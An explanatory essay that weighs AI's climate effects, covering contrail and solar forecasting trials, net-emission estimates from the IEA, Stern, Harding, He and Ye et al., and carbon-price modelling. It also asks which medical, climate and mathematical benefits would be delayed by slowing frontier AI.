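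The statistics may also overstate how certain the result is. The team randomised whole routes for weeks at a time, but its main test shuffled individual flights. Flights on the same route in the same fortnight often share similar weather, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge the infrequent randomisation as a limitation.

In the trial, flights that followed a contrail-avoiding plan showed no statistically significant fuel penalty. The estimated difference was 0.02%, with a range from 1.17% less fuel to 1.16% more. Earlier studies estimated a penalty of 0.1% to 0.2% across an airline's flights, which is far too small for this trial to detect. The treatment group as a whole used 0.55% less fuel than the controls, which the team attributes to remaining differences between the groups. The trial therefore rules out a large fuel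 penalty but cannot show that avoiding contrails uses no extra fuel.

The trial also did not measure warming directly. The team multiplied the contrails it saw by the average warming for the place and time, and estimated that the 112 flights caused 69% less contrail warming. The satellite also misses some thin contrails. In one simulation the team cites, contrails that are visible at some point account for 97% of the heat that contrails trap under clear skies, so the missed ones may not matter much.

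Google and American Airlines employees helped run and write up the trial, and both companies benefit from a good result. The random assignment and delayed satellite analysis make this conflict of interest less of a concern. TechRadar's *Cathay Pacific tests Google AI that dramatically cuts airplane contrails* has since reported that early tests with another airline reduced contrails by 40%.

The trial cut warming from aviation, but the planes burned about as much fuel as before, and no wind turbine, battery or power line became cheaper to build. It is good evidence that a narrow model can change a physical decision and reduce warming, but it provides little evidence about the cost of replacing fossil fuels.

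### What makes a use tractable

Michalak and Platt call a problem tractable when it has good data and a clear benchmark for success. Contrail avoidance suits AI because researchers can later use satellite images to check whether the forecast was right. Solar forecasting meets the same standard, since meters record how much power each region produced. Platt works at Google, but the argument does not depend on the company's products.

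Training a model to find methane leaks is harder, because it needs many examples to learn from. Companies repair the leaks they know about, and nobody has a list of the ones they have missed. Estimating how much carbon forests absorb is harder still, because only about a thousand towers worldwide directly measure the flow of carbon between land and air, each over about a square kilometre. Even with contrails, nobody can directly measure the warming a particular flight causes, because that would require knowing how warm the air would have been without it. Better estimates of each contrail's warming could halve the number of flights diverted to avoid contrails.

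Owners of useful data may also refuse to share it. According to the IEA, policies for open electricity data cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. In its survey of energy companies, a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier to using AI. Much equipment has no digital connection, so software cannot adjust it.

A good forecast is also useless unless someone has the power and a reason to act on it. Britain's grid operator receives the solar forecast and buys the reserve, so it can use a more accurate forecast to cut costs. But a utility that earns a regulated return on what it builds may prefer a new power line to software that gets more from an old one. A builder who tries a low-carbon concrete takes the blame if it cracks, while most of the climate benefit goes to other people.

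American Airlines' dispatchers could choose a contrail-avoiding plan but had little reason to do so. They put safety first, then efficiency, then contrails. Some disliked plans that changed altitude mid-flight, and their screens showed the contrail areas only from above, which made the altitude changes hard to understand. Even when they released a contrail-avoiding plan, about 40% of the flights did not follow it closely enough to count.

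In a larger British trial, air traffic controllers make the decision. ABC News' *The UK and Google test changes to flight paths* (2026) describes Operation Blue Skies, which the British government and Google launched in August 2026. Over two winters, controllers will tell hundreds of aircraft over the eastern North Atlantic to climb or descend by up to 2,000 feet. About 10,000 flights should pass through the area on test days. Controllers can move several planes away from the same patch of air at once, without needing each airline's dispatcher to volunteer.

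## Does AI lower emissions on balance?

Solar forecasting and contrail avoidance can each reduce warming, but AI lowers emissions overall only if the savings from all such uses exceed the emissions from data centres and from any extra economic activity AI causes. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions, largely because they count different effects.

### Three layers of effect

The computing layer covers emissions from making and powering the hardware. The application layer covers what people do with AI, which can lower emissions, as with building controls that save energy, or raise them, as with software that helps drillers find oil. The growth layer covers the wider economy. If AI makes workers and machines more productive, people make, ship and buy more, and most of that takes energy.

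Net change = computing emissions − net savings from applications + emissions from extra growth

Growth can outweigh the other layers because it affects the whole economy. Total emissions equal economic output multiplied by emissions per unit of output. If AI made the economy 25% larger, emissions per unit would have to fall by 20% to keep total emissions unchanged, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025) therefore argues that focusing narrowly on direct emissions misrepresents AI's climate footprint.

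### Savings from wide use

The IEA estimates that existing AI applications could save 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035 if factories, buildings and vehicles adopted them widely. The estimate applies known gains, such as 5% to 10% from better routes and driving, across energy-using sectors and excludes breakthroughs. The saving would be four times what data centres emit that year in the agency's main scenario, and three times what they emit if they grow much faster.

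On those figures, data centres would emit about 350 million tonnes in the main scenario, so a quarter of the possible saving would offset these emissions. But the agency says that nothing now ensures wide adoption and the total effect could be marginal. The saving is about 4% of today's emissions from burning fuel. Economic growth of a little over 4% would cancel it if emissions per unit of output stayed the same.

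A study led from the London School of Economics gives a higher figure. Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, estimate that AI could save 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2035 in three sectors that produce about half of the world's emissions.

| Sector | What AI does | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Helps solar and wind plants deliver up to 20% more electricity | 1.8 |
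| Meat and dairy | Makes alternative proteins tastier and cheaper | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Light road vehicles | Encourages shared trips and cheapens electric cars | 0.5 to 0.6 |

Stern and colleagues estimate how fast people will adopt a product by rating its affordability, attractiveness and accessibility on a five-point scale. They combine the ratings into a score and use it to estimate the product's market share from an S-shaped curve based on how similar technologies spread in the past. They do this for 2035 with and without AI and count the difference as AI's effect, so the result depends on their judgement of how much AI would improve each rating.

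Food accounts for nearly all the difference between the low and high estimates. In the most ambitious case, AI raises alternative proteins' market share to between 27% and 50%, compared with 8% to 14% without it, which would be an extraordinary change in what people eat by 2035. The power estimate is also ambitious. Software can reduce wasted output but cannot increase the available sunlight, so a 20% gain is possible only if plants now lose about a sixth of what they could deliver.

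Stern and colleagues expect data centres to emit 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes, which leaves a net saving of 1.6 to 5 billion. They acknowledge that they leave out rebound effects and economic growth. They also criticise earlier estimates by Microsoft with PwC and Google with BCG, because companies that sell AI produced them without fully disclosing their methods. But their own range is close to Google and BCG's estimate of 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes by 2030.

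### Emissions from faster growth

Anthony Harding and Juan Moreno-Cruz looked at growth and left out the savings. Their paper, which *Environmental Research Letters* published in 2025, first appeared as a preprint: Harding and Moreno-Cruz (2024), in *Watts and Bots*, estimate how much extra energy the United States would use if AI made its industries more productive. They start from ratings of how far AI could help with each of 19,265 work tasks, and combine these into an average for each of 55 industries. They then assume that firms will profitably use AI for 23% of the exposed tasks and save 27% of the labour cost of each:

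0.23 × 0.27 ≈ 0.062

AI therefore saves about 6% of the labour cost of all exposed tasks. Harding and Moreno-Cruz convert this into a rise in each industry's output and assume its energy use and emissions rise in proportion. No industry grows by more than about 0.23%. Emissions rise by 897,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.02% of the US total, and energy use rises by 28 petajoules, or 0.03%.

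Moreno-Cruz told the University of Waterloo that AI's effects on climate "are not that significant". Google funded the research but had no role in the analysis. The estimate is small mainly because it assumes AI will raise output only slightly. It also misses most of AI's own electricity use, because Harding and Moreno-Cruz scale up industries' energy use from 2014, before firms used generative AI. The 28 petajoules equal 7.8 terawatt-hours, while American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023.

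He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, reach a far higher figure for the same country. They leave out data centres and calculate how AI changes energy use in commercial buildings, industry and commercial transport:

ΔE = E × [(1 − η)(1 + ε) − 1]

If AI cuts the energy used per unit of an activity by a share η, and the activity grows by a share ε as a result, total energy use for that activity stays the same when ε = η / (1 − η). For example, if AI cut the fuel needed for each delivery by 20%, a 25% increase in deliveries would cancel the saving.

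He et al. estimate that if firms adopted AI fully, commercial buildings would use 0.22 quads less energy (a quad is about 293 terawatt-hours), while industry would use 1.25 quads more and transport 1.12 quads more. The median estimate of the total is an increase of 2.16 quads, with a range from 0.52 to 4.12. This median is about 80 times the increase that Harding and Moreno-Cruz found. If natural gas supplied all the extra energy, it would add roughly 115 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 2% of American emissions.

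The two results differ so much because the studies make different assumptions about how strongly activity responds to AI. In the middle of He and colleagues' ranges, activity grows by about two thirds in the part of transport that AI could affect. They based those ranges partly on studies of ride-hailing and self-driving cars, because nobody has yet measured the rebound from AI in these sectors. Energy use rose in over 99% of their simulations for industry and transport because they had assumed responses well above the break-even point, and they caution that such percentages are not real-world probabilities. Their study is good evidence that rebound could matter more than data centres, but weak evidence that it will.

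### Growth and carbon debt

*The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, by Sterman and Turliuk (2026), considers growth, efficiency and the timing of emissions together. John Sterman, an MIT professor, and colleagues have built these effects into En-ROADS, a simulator that lets users change assumptions about energy and the economy and see how much the world would warm.

Walsh's *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?* reports that data centres' own emissions would add about 0.1°C of warming by 2100. If AI eventually made the world economy 25% larger, warming in 2100 would rise from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. According to MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026), without new climate policy, even a fourfold cut in AI's energy intensity has a negligible effect on warming, partly because cheaper computing leads people to use more of it.

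The figure of 0.1°C looks high for the simulator's default scenario. Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence in En-ROADS* puts data centres' emissions at 0.4 billion tonnes in 2026 and 1.25 billion in 2100. If emissions rose steadily between those years, they would total about 60 billion tonnes. Slameršak and colleagues estimated that 195 billion tonnes would add roughly 0.1°C, so 60 billion would add about 0.03°C. A smaller direct effect would strengthen Sterman and Turliuk's main point that growth matters more than data centres.

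The growth result depends on the size of the boost, which is zero unless users change it. Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence (AI) FAQs* cites one forecast that AI will raise American output by only 0.7% over ten years, and another that it will add $17 trillion to $27 trillion a year to the world economy. If warming rose in proportion to output, a boost of 0.7% would add less than 0.01°C. En-ROADS also does not directly model AI speeding up climate solutions or making oil and gas cheaper to extract, so users must enter those effects by hand.

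Data centres emit carbon dioxide now, but many of the emissions savings from AI will come only after people have tested, financed and built new technologies. Sterman and Turliuk call the emissions that build up in the meantime a "carbon debt".

Here is an example with invented numbers. AI's computing emits 100 million tonnes a year. Its applications save nothing for five years, then 40 million tonnes in year 6, 80 million in year 7, and so on.

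| Year | Computing emissions | Savings | Net emissions that year | Total debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| 7 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 580 |
| 8 | 100 | 120 | −20 | 560 |
| 10 | 100 | 200 | −100 | 400 |
| 12 | 100 | 280 | −180 | 80 |
| 13 | 100 | 320 | −220 | −140 |

AI reduces annual emissions from year 8, but the carbon debt lasts until year 13. If faster growth added another 50 million tonnes every year, the debt would last until year 16. If the savings began two years earlier, the debt would peak at 380 million tonnes instead of 580 million and end in year 10. Carbon debt is therefore a reason to deploy existing climate applications quickly, whatever happens to frontier AI.

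Sterman and Turliuk add that the extra warming will persist for decades to millennia even if AI eventually makes up for its added emissions. That is true if AI only brings annual emissions back to their old level. If later savings cancel all the added emissions, total emissions end up the same as without AI, and most of the extra warming should disappear. Some of the damage would remain, since melted ice sheets and burned forests do not quickly return.

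Carbon Pulse's *Rapid AI rollout could add nearly 3 bln tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports an estimate that AI could add almost 3 billion tonnes of CO2 before its savings outweigh its footprint. That is about a month of the world's emissions from burning fuel. *Why the Timing of AI Deployment Matters for the Carbon Budget*, from the team that wrote a 2026 paper on AI and carbon budgets, calls for clean electricity to expand fast enough to meet the new demand and says it is not arguing against AI.

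### Adding AI to a climate-economy model

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) combines all three layers. It starts from DICE, a well-known integrated assessment model that includes the damage from warming, and adds an AI sector with its own workers and capital that affects the model in several ways.

AI raises output by speeding up innovation and automating more tasks. It also reduces the damage from a given amount of warming, for example through better flood warnings. Its effect on emissions follows this equation:

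Emissions = (1 − μ) × (1 − Ω) × (σK + σₐKₐ)

K is ordinary capital, such as factories and vehicles, and Kₐ is AI capital, such as data centres. Each dollar of ordinary capital causes emissions of σ, and each dollar of AI capital causes emissions of σₐ, which starts out higher than σ because data centres use a lot of energy. Ω is the share of emissions that AI's applications remove at no extra cost, and μ is the share that people pay to remove, for instance by replacing a gas plant with wind turbines.

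Ye and colleagues consider two futures. In one, AI resembles earlier information technology, and income per person grows by about 2.1% a year, compared with 1.8% in 2100 in standard DICE. In the other, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% a year by 2100. Climate policy stays weak in both, with an average carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year.

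| Future | Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DICE | 61.8 | 3.4°C |
| AI like information technology | 76.2 | 3.5°C |
| AI like an industrial revolution | 111.1 | 4.2°C |

AI therefore adds 0.1°C in one future and 0.8°C in the other. The 0.1°C matches Sterman and Turliuk's figure only by coincidence, because theirs covers data centres alone and this one is the net effect of all three layers. In the information-technology future, growth adds 12.8 billion tonnes in 2100 and computing adds 9.9 billion, which implies that applications save about 8 billion.

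To compare economic gains with climate costs, Ye and colleagues express both as a permanent percentage change in consumption. If AI resembles information technology, its gains are worth 7.6% of consumption, and climate costs reduce that by 1.6 percentage points, or about a fifth. If it resembles an industrial revolution, the gains are worth 87%, and climate costs reduce that by 23 points, or about a quarter. People are still much better off on average in both scenarios, so the paper's title does not mean that AI does more harm than good. The model leaves out catastrophic risk from AI and does not track who gains and who suffers the damage.

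### Would very capable AI make clean energy cheaper?

In the model, AI applications can remove at most 10% of emissions, even in the future where AI transforms the rest of the economy. Ye and colleagues calibrated the savings to 3 billion tonnes in 2035, between the estimates from the IEA and from Stern and colleagues. This calibration is reasonable for existing applications, but an AI capable of causing an industrial revolution would probably cut emissions more than today's software does.

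Ye and colleagues tested how far AI would have to lower the economy's carbon intensity (its emissions per unit of output) to cancel the emissions it causes. They found that AI would have to cut it by about 28% in the information-technology future and about 90% in the other, and they consider the 90% cut unrealistic. The 28% figure fits the model's emissions for 2100. The 90% figure is harder to explain, because a cut of about 50% would bring that year's emissions back to the level in standard DICE. It presumably reflects other years or feedbacks within the model.

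The model also assumes that AI does not reduce the cost of cutting emissions. This is its most questionable assumption in the industrial-revolution future, where AI speeds up innovation across the economy but makes solar panels, batteries and low-carbon steel no cheaper than in standard DICE.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In DICE, the share of emissions that people pay to avoid is approximately

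μ = (p / b)^0.625

where p is the carbon price and b is the cost of avoiding the last and most expensive tonne. Under weak policy, p reaches about $43 in 2100. If b is about $500, people avoid roughly 22% of emissions. If AI halved b, they would avoid 33%, and emissions in the industrial-revolution future would fall from 111 billion tonnes to about 95 billion. To bring them down to the 61.8 billion in standard DICE, AI would have to cut b by nearly 80%. In the information-technology future, a cut of just under 60% would be enough. These figures ignore feedbacks and look only at one year.

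Solar panels have fallen in price by more than 80% since 2010, so reductions of this size are possible. But b includes the hardest emissions to avoid, such as those from aircraft and cement. AI could also make fossil fuels cheaper, and clean energy has to beat their price. Sterman tested a scenario in which AI halved the cost of new nuclear plants. Walsh reports that the climate benefit was negligible, because nuclear power displaced renewables as well as coal and gas. AI would help more if it made many clean technologies cheaper at once, including storage, but the test suggests that a breakthrough in one of them may not solve the problem.

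Other assumptions make the industrial-revolution result look too high. Computing alone adds 40.4 billion tonnes in 2100, more than the whole world now emits from burning fuel. If all of that came from electricity as polluting as what data centres use today, the data centres would need over three times the world's current electricity supply. Ye and colleagues assume that AI capital gets cleaner faster than other capital until 2050 and at the same rate afterwards, but a society as rich as the one in this scenario might well have built a cleaner grid.

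It might also have passed stricter climate laws. In this future, each tonne emitted in 2100 does more than $4,000 of damage, yet emitters pay only about $43. Governments already charge far less than the estimated damage, so some gap is realistic, but one this large is hard to believe. The 0.8°C is best read as a warning about what could happen if AI transformed the economy and neither clean technology nor policy kept up.

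### What a carbon price changes

A carbon price makes emissions more expensive in all three layers, and the government does not have to work out which emissions AI caused. A data centre pays more for gas power, a haulier pays more for the diesel its extra deliveries use, and a growing factory has a reason to switch fuels.

In Ye and colleagues' model, the best carbon tax is the one that maximises people's long-run welfare. It is $105 a tonne in 2050 in both the information-technology and industrial-revolution futures, but by 2100 it reaches $291 in the first and $557 in the second. With this tax, climate costs offset only 3.6% of AI's economic gains in the information-technology future and 1.1% in the industrial-revolution future, where the percentage is smaller partly because the gains are so large. Warming still reaches 2.8°C and 3.3°C respectively this century, compared with 2.6°C in standard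 DICE under its own best tax. Holding warming to 2°C costs more, raising the offsets to 10.6% and 3%.

A higher carbon price can substitute for cheaper clean technology, and vice versa, because μ depends only on the ratio of p to b. In the rough calculation above, a carbon price of about $200 in 2100 would have the same effect on μ as an 80% fall in costs. A government can set a carbon price without waiting for AI to make clean technology cheaper, although voters may resist it.

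A carbon price also covers emissions that company accounts miss. MIT Sloan gives the example of an AI data centre that takes carbon-free power from an existing nuclear plant, leaving other customers to draw more electricity from coal and gas plants. The extra emissions do not appear in the technology company's accounts, but under a carbon price the power plants would pay for them.

Strong climate policy need not hold back AI. In the model, limiting warming to 2°C raises the best rate of investment in AI in 2100 from 3.3% to 3.7% of output in the information-technology scenario, and from 5.1% to 12.7% in the industrial-revolution scenario, because investment in AI is more rewarding when there is less climate damage. People who want to develop AI for its economic benefits therefore have a reason to support a carbon price.

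The carbon price matters even more if warming does more harm than Ye and colleagues assume in their main results. With the most severe damage estimate they tested and weak policy, climate costs equal 106% of the gains from AI that resembles information technology. The best carbon tax is then much higher, at $849 a tonne in 2050, and it reduces climate costs to 8% of the gains.

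## Which benefits depend on more advanced models

Most of the emissions savings that researchers have estimated would come from existing software, so they would still be possible if frontier AI slowed down. A slowdown would rule out only the benefits that depend on models nobody has built yet, but people who argue about delay often count every good use of AI among the losses.

### A test for a promised benefit

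To find out whether a benefit belongs in the cost of delay, ask whether today's AI could deliver it, what else holds it up, and how much sooner a better model would bring it. For a research problem, the answers fit into a short formula:

Loss = min(a, m + s + b) − min(a, m + b)

Here a is the time the work would take with today's tools, m is the wait for a better model, b is the time the work would take with that model, and s is the length of the slowdown. The "min" means people take whichever route finishes first.

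Suppose today's tools would find a drug in 18 months, while a model due in 6 months would find it 6 months after its release. Without a slowdown, the drug would be ready for trials after 12 months. A one-year slowdown would push the new model's result back to 24 months, so researchers would finish sooner with today's tools, and the drug would be delayed by 6 months. The delay would be a full year if today's tools could never find the drug, and zero if they could find it within 12 months.

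The trials that follow don't change this loss, but a government could make up for a one-year slowdown by taking a year off the approval process. Patients would then get the drug as early as they would have without the slowdown.

### Breast screening

Breast screening clearly doesn't need a better model. In Sweden two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and Lund University says these specialists are in short supply. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, describe a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to screening with AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

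Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that, in earlier results from the same trial, radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

The trial mainly aimed to check that AI did not increase interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that chance could explain. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. AI therefore found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared between rounds. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening anyway, and some might never have caused harm. The trial is strong evidence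 that AI saves radiologists' time and finds more cancers, but it does not show how many deaths AI would prevent.

The first women joined in April 2021, over a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so no later advance in frontier models contributed to the result. The last joined in December 2022, and the researchers then had to wait two years to count the interval cancers, a wait that a more advanced model could not have shortened. Women elsewhere could benefit from this kind of software as soon as their health services buy it, test it on local patients and train staff to use it.

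### A drug for scarred lungs

Drug discovery depends more on how good the AI is. Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Its software identified the protein TNIK as a promising target in late 2019 and helped design a molecule to block it. The review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts the time from choosing the target to refining the molecule at about 18 months, compared with a typical four to five years.

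In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that regulators usually require before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI speeds up the early research but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

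| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing the drug | Late 2019 to 2021 | About 1.5 years |
| Early trials and preparation for Phase 3 | 2021 to September 2026 | About 5 years |
| Phase 3 trial | September 2026 to December 2029 | 3.25 years |
| Application and approval | December 2029 to September 2030 | 0.75 years |

Discovery takes up about a seventh of the total time. If a better model had done that stage instantly, patients could have had the drug in early 2029 instead of late 2030. That would matter a great deal to people with this disease, but faster discovery alone could not have saved more time than that.

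Insilico expects to spend 26 months enrolling 320 patients at about 50 sites, which is longer than it took to design the drug. That is about one patient per site every four months. Each patient then takes the drug or a placebo for a year. If the sites could enrol patients twice as fast, the results would come 13 months sooner, saving almost as much time as instant discovery would. Existing AI can already help match patients to trials, so slowing frontier AI need not delay faster enrolment.

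Approval would not guarantee access either, since insurers and health services would still have to agree to pay. The drug may also fail. AJMC reports that in an earlier 12-week trial, patients taking 60 mg a day gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on the placebo lost 20. But the 95% ranges, 11 to 186 for the drug and −116 to 76 for the placebo, overlap widely. Liver toxicity was also one of the two most common side effects that led patients to stop treatment.

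### Where a better model could help medicine most

Other drugs discovered with AI show a similar pattern. Developers test a drug's safety in Phase 1, then look for signs of benefit in Phase 2. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports results from Jayatunga and colleagues, who found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded in Phase 1, well above the industry's usual rate. Only 4 of 10 succeeded in Phase 2, which is about average.

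*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a convincing explanation. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and how the body handles it, and AI has become good at designing molecules that do well on both. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. Ten drugs are too few to be conclusive, since the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. But a separate comparison of small companies, described by Roland (2026) in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, also found an advantage for AI in Phase 1 and none in Phase 2.

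A more capable model could help most by predicting which drug targets will work. If it raised the Phase 2 success rate from 40% to 80%, the same number of trials would yield twice as many promising drugs. A slowdown would postpone that gain, and reforming hospitals or regulators would not fully replace it.

Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster clinical trials, doubts that a more advanced model would be enough. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo points out that most AI for drug development is trained on data from animals and cells in dishes, which is an imperfect guide to how drugs work in people. Better predictions would require more data from human trials, so the models can improve only as fast as researchers run those trials.

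Teslo also disputes Amodei's suggestion that trials of better drugs might take only a year. A higher chance of success does not make a trial faster, because researchers still have to recruit patients and wait for the disease to progress. For example, scientists have an unusually reliable rat test for drugs against osteoporosis, which weakens bones. About 84% of Phase 3 trials of these drugs succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two are in late-stage development. A trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years to count enough fractures, and can cost up to $1 billion.

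Amodei's prediction has more in its favour than Teslo allows, because the size of a trial depends on how well the drug works:

Patients needed ∝ 1 / (size of effect)²

If a drug has twice the effect, a trial needs about a quarter as many patients to show that it works. A trial like rentosertib's would need 80 patients instead of 320, and sites enrolling at the same pace could recruit them in under seven months instead of 26. But each patient would still take the drug for a year, and regulators might insist on a larger trial to look for rare side effects. Very good drugs would therefore make some trials considerably shorter, but wouldn't bring every trial down to a year.

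Governments could speed up clinical trials without better AI. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most early trials and the researchers only have to notify the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo that sites there can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as in the United States. Regulators could also accept more early signs of benefit, such as bone density instead of fractures, although getting bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials took 12 years.

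Without such changes, better discovery may mainly add to the treatments waiting for trials, and a slowdown would then harm patients less. The consulting firm Bain reports that trials take over a third longer than they did a decade ago and that more than half of trial sites are short of capacity.

### Climate uses under the same test

Existing AI can deliver many of AI's climate benefits. The IEA's estimate of savings in 2035 covers only existing applications, so a slowdown that didn't restrict deployment would still allow all of those savings. The table applies the test to several uses.

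| Use | What today's AI can do | What else holds it up | What a better general model might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar forecasts and contrail avoidance | Make useful forecasts with narrow models | Staff need the authority and a reason to act | Little |
| Grid connection requests | Find gaps and contradictions in documents | Permits, substations and rules | Fewer mistakes for engineers to catch |
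| New materials for batteries and steel | Suggest candidates to test | Laboratory tests, ageing and manufacturing | Fewer failed experiments |
| Commercial fusion | Help control plasma in experiments | Durable walls, fuel supply and cost | Faster design of the whole plant |

The last column is the least certain, especially for materials and fusion, where nobody knows how much a better model could help with the remaining problems. Today's tools might take decades to produce a breakthrough, or never produce one, in which case a slowdown could delay it by as long as the slowdown lasts. Even so, a breakthrough would affect emissions only years later, after companies had built factories and power plants.

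For some climate problems, the main shortage is data. Michalak and Platt describe models that predict which streets a flood will reach, so that emergency services can evacuate people in time. Disasters are rare, and detailed satellite records are short, so the models have few examples to learn from. Engineers can simulate thousands more disasters, but it is hard to tell whether the simulations resemble real ones. A more capable model would face the same shortage, although it might learn more from each example. Michalak and Platt still expect future AI to help with climate problems that are intractable today.

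### Mathematical proofs in 2026

The strongest evidence that frontier progress matters comes from mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede report in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026, and that OpenAI released hundreds of solutions to other open questions in October. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote out its results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

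In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of code. Two organisations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

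Claude is a general model that people also use to write emails and software. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and decades of work with specialised software had failed too. If companies had slowed frontier development a year earlier, the proof would probably have come later. A model that can combine ideas in number theory might also do so in chemistry or biology. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge called what he saw "one dawn across science of something far greater".

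People still contributed a great deal. Alpöge steered the search, starting in a simpler area of mathematics and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He said Claude made a key suggestion near the end. The Navier-Stokes result started a dispute over how much credit mathematicians deserved. These cases show what frontier models can do with expert guidance, but they are weaker evidence of what the models could do alone.

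De Toffoli and Duede object that these proofs do not give people insight, as a proof should. That is a serious objection if the purpose of mathematics is to understand the world, but it matters less for medicine or energy. A patient can benefit from a drug that nobody fully understands if trials show it is safe and effective.

### Why experiments are slower

In mathematics, a model can try an idea, have a computer check it and try again without any physical experiments. A biologist has to grow cells, and a battery engineer has to charge and discharge a battery for months. Mathematicians also start with complete definitions, while much of what a biologist needs to know about a disease is not written down.

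When each experiment depends on the last, the time needed is roughly

Total time = number of rounds × time per round

Forty rounds of experiments take 40 days if each round lasts a day, but 20 years if each is a six-month battery test. If a better model chose experiments so well that it needed only ten rounds, the battery work would take five years. Frontier progress could therefore save more time in slow fields than in fast ones, though five years is still much longer than it takes to check a proof.

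In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had proposed experiments for a robotic laboratory and used the results to choose the next ones. Over several rounds, this reduced the cost of making a protein by 40%. This is good evidence that a general model can improve a real experimental process. But the reactions took only hours and their protein yield was easy to measure, so the task was closer to mathematics than most experiments are.

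Robots can run experiments quickly and still measure the results wrongly. Other chemists disputed what the Californian robotic laboratory had made in 2023, and a model that learned from mistaken results would choose its next experiments badly. By contrast, the proof-checking software Lean rejects a mathematical proof with a faulty step.

The mathematical results may not directly help engineers either. The Navier-Stokes problem is whether smooth solutions to the equations always exist. Designers of wind turbines and aircraft have calculated approximate solutions for decades without knowing the answer.

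### Are narrow tools enough?

Some people think a well-run society should be able to deal with climate change without AGI, because nuclear power has been mature for decades and renewables are already cheap. Evidence from medicine gives this view some support, since one narrow AI system improved breast screening and another helped find a drug in 18 months.

Their opponents reply that clean electricity is only part of the answer. About a quarter of greenhouse gas emissions come from sources other than energy use, such as livestock and the chemical reactions in cement. Many plans for limiting warming also rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air on a scale nobody has achieved. Poorer countries may be unable to afford to decarbonise at today's prices. As populations age, there may also be fewer young researchers to invent better technology, and AI could make up for the shortage.

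These are good reasons to want more innovation, but they don't show that it has to come from frontier AI. Governments could pay for more research, and researchers could use narrow models far more widely. For emissions cuts in the next ten years, the evidence favours the view that narrow tools are enough, because most of the available savings depend on building and adopting things that already work.

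The largest medical hopes are more likely to depend on advanced models. Amodei expects future AI to cure most major diseases, but the record of narrow tools gives little reason to think that they could do this on their own. They have designed better molecules, but there is no evidence yet that they choose better targets. If cures on that scale are possible at all, they probably need AI that can reason across the whole of biology, so a slowdown would delay them.

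The distinction between general and narrow tools is also unclear in practice, because general models can write the code for narrow ones and GPT-5 did the work of a specialised laboratory planner.

### If transformative AI comes late

Nobody knows when AI will be able to transform the economy. One median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus put the arrival of a strong form of AGI in 2033, with a one-in-four chance that it would come after 2045. Such forecasts change quickly, but even people who expect AGI soon should allow for the chance that it comes late or does less for the climate than they hoped.

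A short slowdown would add little warming. The estimate from Slameršak and colleagues implies that five years of emissions at the 2021 rate add roughly 0.1°C. If a future model would immediately cut the world's emissions by 10%, and a slowdown delayed it by two years, the world would emit about 8 billion extra tonnes of carbon dioxide, adding about 0.004°C. Even if the model would have ended all emissions immediately, the same delay would add about 0.04°C.

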